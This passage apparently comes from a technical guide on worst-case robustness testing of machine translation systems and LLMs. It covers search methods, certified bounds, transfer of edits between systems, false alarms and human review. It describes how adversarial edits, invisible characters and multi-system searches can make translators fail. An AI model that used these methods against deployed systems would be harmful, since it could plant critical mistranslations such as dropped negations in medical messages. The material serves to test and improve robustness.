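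As with random sampling, the highest loss that a search finds can't exceed the true worst-case loss, so a weak search makes a system look more robust than it is. It can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose the true worst-case losses are 0.80 for system A and 0.65 for system B, but the search finds only 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. The tester would choose A even though its true worst-case loss is higher.

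The Seq2Sick paper concludes that text-to-text models are inherently more robust than convolutional classifiers. A low attack success rate can't establish this, since the attack may be weak. When Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues adapted Seq2Sick to their own test, it succeeded for 27% to 37% of sentences, depending on the model and language. Their relaxed search succeeded for 65% to 73% and kept the sentences closer to the originals on their similarity measure.

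A basic check is to compare the search with random edits, using the same constraint set, budget and number of translations for both. If the search does no better, it may be faulty, or the test may be too easy. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed every word in a text, BLEU scores fell so low that the choice of edit hardly mattered. In German, gradient-guided swaps of neighbouring letters reduced the score to 4.94 and random swaps to 4.74.

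The gradient search did much better than random edits at the more specific goal of removing one chosen word from the translation while leaving the rest intact. This kind of search is suited to finding critical errors. For example, a hospital could use the probability of "not" alone as the loss to search for edits that make the word disappear from a translation.

Kalikman and colleagues also tried replacing two random common words, which lowered xCOMET more than their two-phase search did for all five languages and all five systems they tested. Over the three systems in their main results, xCOMET averaged about 0.75 with random replacements and 0.82 with the search. The search can still be useful, because it had to produce fluent text and the random replacements did not. But these results show that a large fall in quality is weak evidence of a good search unless both methods follow the same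 rules.

Besides raising the budget, the tester should check the search by raising the effort at a fixed budget, for example by doubling the beam width. In the example with edits A, B and C, a beam of one finds a loss of 0.40 and a beam of two finds 0.80. If more effort keeps finding higher losses, the search hasn't finished. If the loss stops rising, that is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search has found the worst allowed input, because a wider beam can miss the same inputs as a narrow one.

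The tester should use more than one search method, for instance a black-box search as well as a gradient search, and report the highest valid loss that any of them finds. With a budget of one or two edits, the tester can often try every variant and see how close the search comes to the true maximum. If a search misses the maximum when two edits are allowed, it is unlikely to find it when four are allowed.

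### Upper bounds

A certified upper bound is a value that the loss provably cannot exceed under any permitted change. Together with the highest loss found by a search, it would give a range that must contain the true worst case.

One method, interval bound propagation, computes a range that must contain each unit's value. Suppose the word "tablets" may be kept or replaced with "pills" or "tabs", and the three words have the vectors (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 0). The first number lies between 2 and 4, and the second between 0 and 2. If a unit adds the two numbers, the method gives an upper bound of 4 + 2 = 6. The true maximum is 5, for "pills", because no permitted word has the vector (4, 2). The bound is valid but too high, and the excess usually grows from layer to layer. Researchers have obtained useful bounds this way mainly for fairly small text classifiers with lists of permitted synonyms.

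Proving a worst-case bound is harder for translation. A bound on the negative log-likelihood of a fixed reference is possible in principle because the earlier reference tokens don't change. But a proof about the translation that a user reads would have to cover every token the system might choose and everything that could follow it.

Randomised smoothing works with any network because it treats the system as a black box. Suppose a system translates many copies of a 20-word sentence, each showing only two random words, and losses run from 0 to 1. Changing one word affects only the one in ten copies that show it, so the average loss can't rise by more than 0.1, whatever the new word is. But a translation based on two words is useless. Showing 18 words may make the translations usable, but the guarantee then limits the rise only to 0.9. Either way, the guarantee applies to the average over the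 masked copies, not to the system's translation of the full sentence.

No certificate of this kind appears to be in practical use for a full-size translation system. Testers can guarantee that they have found the exact maximum only by trying every change in a small constraint set, and the guarantee holds only for the sentences they tested.

### Transfer between systems

Testers could avoid repeating a computationally intensive search if its results also worked on other systems. Merkhofer and colleagues tested this with eight systems that translated English into German, Czech or Chinese. They made a set of edited sentences for each system and tried it on the other seven, which gives 56 combinations. A set counted as successful only if it reduced the translations' similarity to the reference by more than the edits had reduced the source sentences' similarity to the originals.

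Every set of edits succeeded on the system it came from. Of the 56 transfers to other systems, 16 succeeded when the search had used reference translations, but only 2 did when it had used just the system's own translation of the original sentence. Merkhofer and colleagues suggest that the search without references may often have changed parts of the translation that were already wrong. Similar systems did not obviously share weaknesses, and edits made for one multilingual model transferred no better between its three target languages.

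These counts depend on a correction to chrF, whose scores aren't comparable across languages. For instance, the same two news statements had a similarity of 0.89 in English and 0.24 in Chinese. Without the correction, there would have been 31 and 9 successful transfers.

Searching on several systems at once worked better. When Merkhofer and colleagues chose edits that did well on average against seven systems, the edits succeeded on the eighth in 7 of 8 cases with references and 4 of 8 without. An attacker who can't query the target could therefore still have some success by searching for edits on several other systems.

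Other studies report more transfer. Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters that worked on Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's. The TransFool paper reports that its attacks transfer even between systems with different target languages. Some of this transfer could come from edits that change the input's meaning, since these lower any system's score against the old reference. When an edit lowers every system's score, the tester should therefore check whether the edit is valid before concluding that the systems share a weakness.

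Reusing failures can also distort a comparison. If a tester finds the worst edits for system A and then runs them on system B, B will probably look more robust, because the tester never searched for B's weaknesses. In a fair comparison, the tester runs a separate search on each system, with the same constraint set, budget and number of translations.

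## Checking that the failures found are real

A reported failure is a false alarm if the changed sentence means something different from the original, or if the translation was acceptable. Searches are especially prone to false alarms because they select edits that produce a high loss, and an edit that changes the meaning usually does so when the reference translation stays the same.

Suppose an automatic check of meaning passes 1,000 changed versions of a sentence, but 20 of them alter the meaning. Even a perfect translation of those 20 has a loss of 0.8 against the old reference. Of the 980 valid versions, five cause real failures with a loss of 0.7, and the rest have a loss of 0.1. A random sample would contain about 2% invalid versions, but the 20 with the highest loss are all invalid, and the real failures rank 21st to 25th. A stronger search makes this worse, because a weaker one might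 have missed the 20 invalid versions.

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked text classifiers with a beam search that replaced or deleted words until the classifier changed its answer. On a fact-checking data set, the search succeeded with nearly every text, and the altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 out of 1 on a learned metric. When the search found several successful versions of a text, it kept the most similar one. But human judges found that only 7% of a sample preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The researchers attribute this mainly to the language model that suggested the replacements, which offered words that fitted the context whether or not they meant the same. Nearly all the judged texts came from attacks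 on a single classifier, so the rate could be different for others.

### Meaning kept in the source, lost in the translation

Michel and colleagues proposed a criterion for translation in 2019: a successful perturbation preserves the meaning of the source sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation. To apply it, a tester needs two similarity scores between 0 and 1. The score s_src(x, x') compares the source sentence before and after the change, and s_tgt compares a translation with the reference. The relative decrease in translation quality is

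d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, f(x)) − s_tgt(y, f(x'))) / s_tgt(y, f(x)), or 0 if the score did not fall

When quality falls, this is 1 minus the robustness ratio of Niu and colleagues. Dividing by the original score makes results more comparable between languages, because a pair that is easy to translate starts with a higher score and has more to lose. The success score adds the two parts:

S = s_src(x, x') + d_tgt

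If the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, d_tgt is 0.25. S is then 1.10 for a source similarity of 0.85 and 0.95 for a source similarity of 0.70.

The threshold is 1 because S > 1 is equivalent to d_tgt > 1 − s_src, which means the translation has lost a larger share of its score than the source sentence has lost of its similarity. S is exactly 1 for an unchanged sentence and roughly 1 for a heavily edited sentence that the system translates faithfully. If an edit replaces half the sentence with unrelated text, a correct translation will differ from the old reference by about half, so S will be near 1 even though d_tgt is high.

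Michel and colleagues tested translation into English from Czech, German and French. They used two architectures, an older recurrent network called an LSTM and a Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, and trained versions that read whole words and versions that read subwords. Their gradient search made three substitutions per sentence, either without restriction, with nearest-neighbour words only or with letter swaps only, and they measured both similarities with chrF. These are the results for the French–English Transformer that reads whole words:

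| Constraint | s_src | d_tgt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.96 |
| Character swaps | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.09 |

The unrestricted search was the best attack by d_tgt alone, but it damaged the source sentence even more than the translation. Character swaps were the only constraint with an S above 1 for all twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. Nearest neighbours never reached 1, and the unrestricted search exceeded 1 only once, by less than 0.01.

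Part of the advantage for swaps arises because chrF penalises a swapped letter less than a true synonym that looks nothing like the original. METEOR, a metric that also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches, gave nearest neighbours higher source similarity scores than swaps in Czech and German, but not in French.

The figures are for small systems from 2019, and the word-based systems treated every misspelling as an unknown word. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how current systems would score, but the method works with any system and any pair of similarity measures.

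### How well automatic scores match human judgement

To choose a similarity measure, Michel and colleagues asked people to rate how close two sentences were in meaning:

| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different, or one of them is meaningless |
| 1 | Same topic but different meaning |
| 2 | Some key information differs |
| 3 | Key information is the same but details differ |
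| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, with some unnatural expressions |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed |

A meaning-preserving perturbation should get at least a 4. A rating of 3 isn't enough for a worst-case test, because the detail that differs could be the day of an appointment.

Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. They rated 900 pairs of original and changed French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. The correlations with the automatic metrics were:

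| Language | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (source side) | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English (translation side) | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, although its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 leaves plenty of room for error on a single sentence. For pairs that differed only by character swaps, the correlation with chrF fell to 0.383.

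Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF score above 78. A filter that accepts every change scoring above 78 would therefore keep most good changes, but it might also let in many bad ones, because the 90% figure does not include pairs with lower ratings. Suppose 300 of the 900 pairs preserved the meaning, and 270 of those scored above 78. If 200 of the other 600 pairs also scored above 78, only 270 of the 470 accepted pairs, or 57%, would be valid.

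S has the same weakness. Suppose adding "not" to a sentence gives a source similarity of 0.90, and the correct translation of the new sentence scores 15% lower against the old reference. S is then 1.05, so the correct translation counts as a successful attack.

The two similarities must also be on comparable scales, because chrF scores differ between languages. Merkhofer and colleagues, who used S, corrected for this with parallel texts. They cut matching random stretches out of the same sentences in each language, compared them in pairs, and recorded the distribution of scores for each language. They could then convert a Chinese score into the English score with the same rank.

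Their results also show why an average S can mislead. When the search had no reference translations, the average was above 1 for all eight systems, but S was below 1 for 33% of individual sentences. In one clear success, changing "Thursday" to "Today (thursday)" in a sentence about the Sacramento police led a system to write "Samstag" (Saturday). The source similarity was 0.94 and d_tgt was 0.32, so S was 1.26.

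### False alarms also damage repairs

Developers often try to repair a system by training it on the failures a test has found, each paired with the original reference translation. If the edit to the source sentence changed its meaning, this teaches the system a wrong translation. Michel and colleagues trained a word-based LSTM only on changed sentences. Its chrF score on ordinary test sentences fell by 2.3 to 3.2 points, depending on the language, when the changes were unrestricted, and by 0.5 points or less when they were character swaps.

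Training on swaps also made the model more resistant to them. For French, new character swaps reduced translation quality by 15.7% after this training, compared with 23.6% before it and 25.7% after training on unrestricted changes. Giving the original sentences half the weight in training removed most of the harm to ordinary translation, but training on unrestricted changes still gave no protection against swaps.

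### When the reference no longer applies

If an edit changes the meaning of the source sentence, the simplest response is to discard it and continue the search. But the system may still have mistranslated the edited sentence, and a tester may want to know about it. To check, a translator can write new references for a few dozen sentences, but not for every candidate in a search.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, show that scoring against the old reference can hide a real error or signal a false one. In October 2020, Google Translate gave the same Chinese translation, which says that Biden won, for "John Biden just win the election" and for the version with "lost". The second translation is wrong but looks perfect against the old reference. In another case, they changed a Chinese sentence about "high and new technologies"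 to be about high-level leadership. The system translated the new sentence properly, but the BLEU score against the old reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9.

Their solution is to translate each sentence into the target language and back again. If g is a second system that translates in the opposite direction and s is a similarity score (BLEU in their experiments), the adversarial effect is

E(x, x') = s(x, g(f(x))) − s(x', g(f(x')))

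The method compares each source sentence only with its own reconstruction, so x' may mean something different from x. An edit counts as a failure if E exceeds a chosen threshold, round-trip translation reproduced the original sentence reasonably well, and the original sentence's translation was good.

If the verb in the Biden sentence is corrected to "won", and f produces the Chinese for "won" for both the original and the version with "lost", an accurate g will return "won" both times. The original comes back intact, but "lost" comes back as "won", so E is positive and the test catches the error.

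Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the words in each sentence and searched for the highest E. For a Chinese-to-English Transformer, the reconstruction score fell by an average of 96%. That figure may be too high, because they had tuned g on the test sets the original sentences came from, which probably helped it reconstruct the originals but not the changed versions. For English to German, where they had tuned g on earlier test sets, the score still fell by 92%.

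A more basic problem is that E measures f and g together. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, give the example of a Chinese sentence in which "huge" was changed to "light" (in weight). The system under test, f, translated the new sentence well, but the backward system, g, translated it back poorly. E was therefore high, and the error was wrongly attributed to f. A search that maximises E will look for weaknesses in g as well as in f.

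They therefore add a round trip that starts in the target language. Let y' = f(x'), the translation of the changed sentence. The two relative falls are

r_src = (s(x, g(f(x))) − s(x', g(f(x')))) / s(x, g(f(x)))

r_tgt = (s(y, f(g(y))) − s(y', f(g(y')))) / s(y, f(g(y)))

An edit counts as a genuine failure of f if r_src is above one threshold and r_tgt is below another. A low r_tgt suggests that g can handle y', so the fault in the first round trip probably lies with f. Lai and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.5 for translation from English into German and French. Suppose the original source sentence has a reconstruction score of 0.60 and the reference has one of 0.50. Here are two invented edits:

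| | Score of x' after its round trip | r_src | Score of y' after its round trip | r_tgt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Counts as a failure of f |
| Edit B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Rejected, since g may be to blame |

A test with a single round trip would have accepted both.

For English to French, the extra condition removed about 10% of the examples. Retraining on the remaining examples raised the BLEU score on noisy real text by 1.34 points, compared with 0.71 points without the condition. This is indirect evidence that the condition removed bad examples, since the BLEU gain measures the benefit for training and not whether people would agree with the rejections.

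Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also reject genuine failures, because f takes part in the second round trip too and may itself cause the fall. The worst translations may be especially likely to be rejected. If f keeps repeating one phrase, the two systems are unlikely to translate that output back and forth accurately, so r_tgt could be high and the test would discard the failure.

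Round trips also miss mistakes that the backward system reverses. Nematus copied most of Belinkov and Bisk's scrambled German words into its English output. A backward system that copied them again would reconstruct the sentence perfectly, and E would show no problem. Conversely, BLEU penalises a harmless synonym in the reconstruction.

Round trips are therefore useful for finding candidate failures among edits that change the meaning, but a person should confirm them. A quality estimator is an alternative that needs no backward system. For these edits, it should receive x' as the source instead of the clean sentence, because the translation has to match the new meaning.

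### How often automatic changes keep their meaning

Most human studies of this question cover English texts for classifiers, where a change is valid as long as the correct label stays the same. The standard for translation is stricter, because "The film was superb" and "The film was decent" are both positive reviews but need different translations.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge reviews that nine word-replacement methods had altered. The participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews the original label. This figure ranged from 87.5% for the best method to 55.4% for the two worst, which is hardly better than guessing between positive and negative. The participants also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the methods account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement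 on the altered ones.

The changes preserved meaning less well than they preserved labels. Meaning preservation averaged 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 meant "somehow" preserved and 3 meant "almost" preserved. Even TextFooler, which kept the label in 86% of cases, averaged only 2.47. For translation, the share of invalid changes would therefore probably be well above 28%.

The altered reviews also sounded unnatural to participants, who suspected a computer of altering 60% of them, compared with 21% of the originals. Whether that matters depends on who is supposed to have made the changes.

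Software tests have a similar problem. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) studied examples from four methods for testing language software and found that 44% were false alarms. In total, 85% were false alarms, unnaturally worded, or both. The paper counts an example as a false alarm only if the correct answer has changed and the software gave the new one, so the tester wrongly records an error.

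Similarity scores for whole sentences can miss edits that change the meaning. One method changed "after 100% charged" to "after 100% indicted" in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in. The sentence score stayed high because all the other words were the same, and the two words are synonyms in legal contexts. AEON, a tool for checking test cases, therefore also compares a window of five tokens around each edit and gives extra weight to the least similar window. It detected changes of meaning better than earlier metrics, with an average precision of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. That is good enough for choosing which examples a person should read first, but not for replacing human review.

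The wording of the question also affects the answer. Morris and colleagues ask people whether the changes preserve the meaning. They advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call sentences similar if only a few words differ. For grammar, they prefer an automatic checker, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that such a checker reported errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while people noticed newly introduced errors in 40.6%.

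More recent studies give mixed results. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o checked film reviews altered by five word-level attacks. Depending on the attack, 61% to 66% of the reviews passed for meaning and 28% to 38% for fluency. Rewrites by LLMs do better. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three annotators examined 300 of them and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic, though a text can stay on topic and still change a detail such as a dose. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared people and models that had to rewrite statements without changing their meaning. The researchers excluded 70 of 293 human rewrites because the meaning had changed, but none of the models' rewrites. LLMs may therefore be a better source of candidate paraphrases than word lists, or even people working in a hurry.

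Using an LLM as the judge is riskier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared LLM judges with human judgments on 6,442 examples from tests of whether attacks make models produce harmful answers. LLM judges usually agree well with people on fixed test sets, but here they were, on average, only slightly better than chance, and they overestimated the attacks' success. Judging translations is a different task, but LLM judges could be unreliable there too, because a search selects unusual texts. A tester who wants to use one should first compare it with human ratings of the search's own results, not of random edits.

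### What to review by hand

The people who review the failures need to separate four cases:

| | Translation of x' is wrong | Translation of x' is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | Real failure | False alarm caused by the loss |
| Meaning changed | Real error, but outside Δ | False alarm caused by the constraint set |

Both cases in the bottom row are false alarms for a test of meaning-preserving changes, but a developer will still want to see the real translation errors among them, so these are worth recording separately. If most false alarms are in the top row, the tester needs a better metric or more references. If most are in the bottom row, the rules of Δ are too loose.

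A review could follow these steps:

1. Show a translator x' alone and ask whether y would be an acceptable translation.
2. Show x and x' together and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, using the scale from 0 to 5. Reject anything below 4.
3. Ask whether f(x') is an acceptable translation of x', and check numbers, names and negations individually.
4. Translate x and x' several more times, to make sure that the edit caused the failure and not the system's randomness.
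5. Mix in unchanged sentences and good human translations to see how often the reviewers themselves raise false alarms.

Two people should judge each case, with a third to settle disagreements. The sample must come from the worst results, because the false-alarm rate among random edits is a poor estimate of the rate among the worst ones. If reviewers find 12 false alarms among 50 randomly chosen worst cases, the estimated rate is 24%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

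For a small test, the reviewers can check the worst case for every sentence. If the hospital in Montreal tests 200 messages and each review takes two minutes, one person can finish in less than seven hours. When a worst case is a false alarm, the tester should replace it with the next-worst change that passes review, instead of assuming that the system has no weakness there. Suppose the mean worst-case loss is 0.60, and 60 of the 200 results are false alarms with an average loss of 0.80. If the worst valid changes found for those 60 messages have an average loss of 0.30, the corrected mean is 0.45.

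### What to report

A test report should give enough detail, especially about the constraints, for someone else to repeat the test. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than an older genetic algorithm's only because TextFooler used looser constraints. When both searches used the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

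This is what the hospital's report could contain, with invented results:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, instruction and number of runs per input | One dated LLM version, a fixed instruction, five runs |
| Constraint set Δ | Every permitted kind of change, and the exclusions | Typing errors, capitals and full stops, but no edits to digits or names of medicines |
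| Budget ε | The measure of size and every limit tested | Edited words: 0, 1, 2 and 4, with 4 for the results below |
| Loss L | The loss for the search, the loss reported, and the metric versions | COMET for the search, 1 − chrF for the report |
| Search effort | Method, translations per sentence, and a comparison with random edits | Beam of five, up to 14,500 translations per message |
| Average-case loss | The mean over random permitted changes, next to the loss on unchanged text | 0.22, compared with 0.20 on unchanged text |
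| Worst-case loss | The highest loss found per sentence, averaged, before and after review | 0.60 before, 0.45 after |
| False-alarm rate | The number reviewed, who reviewed them, and the cause of each false alarm | 60 of 200, of which 45 changed the meaning and 15 had acceptable translations |

The tester should also publish the changed sentences and their translations, after removing anything private, so that readers can judge whether the failures are real.
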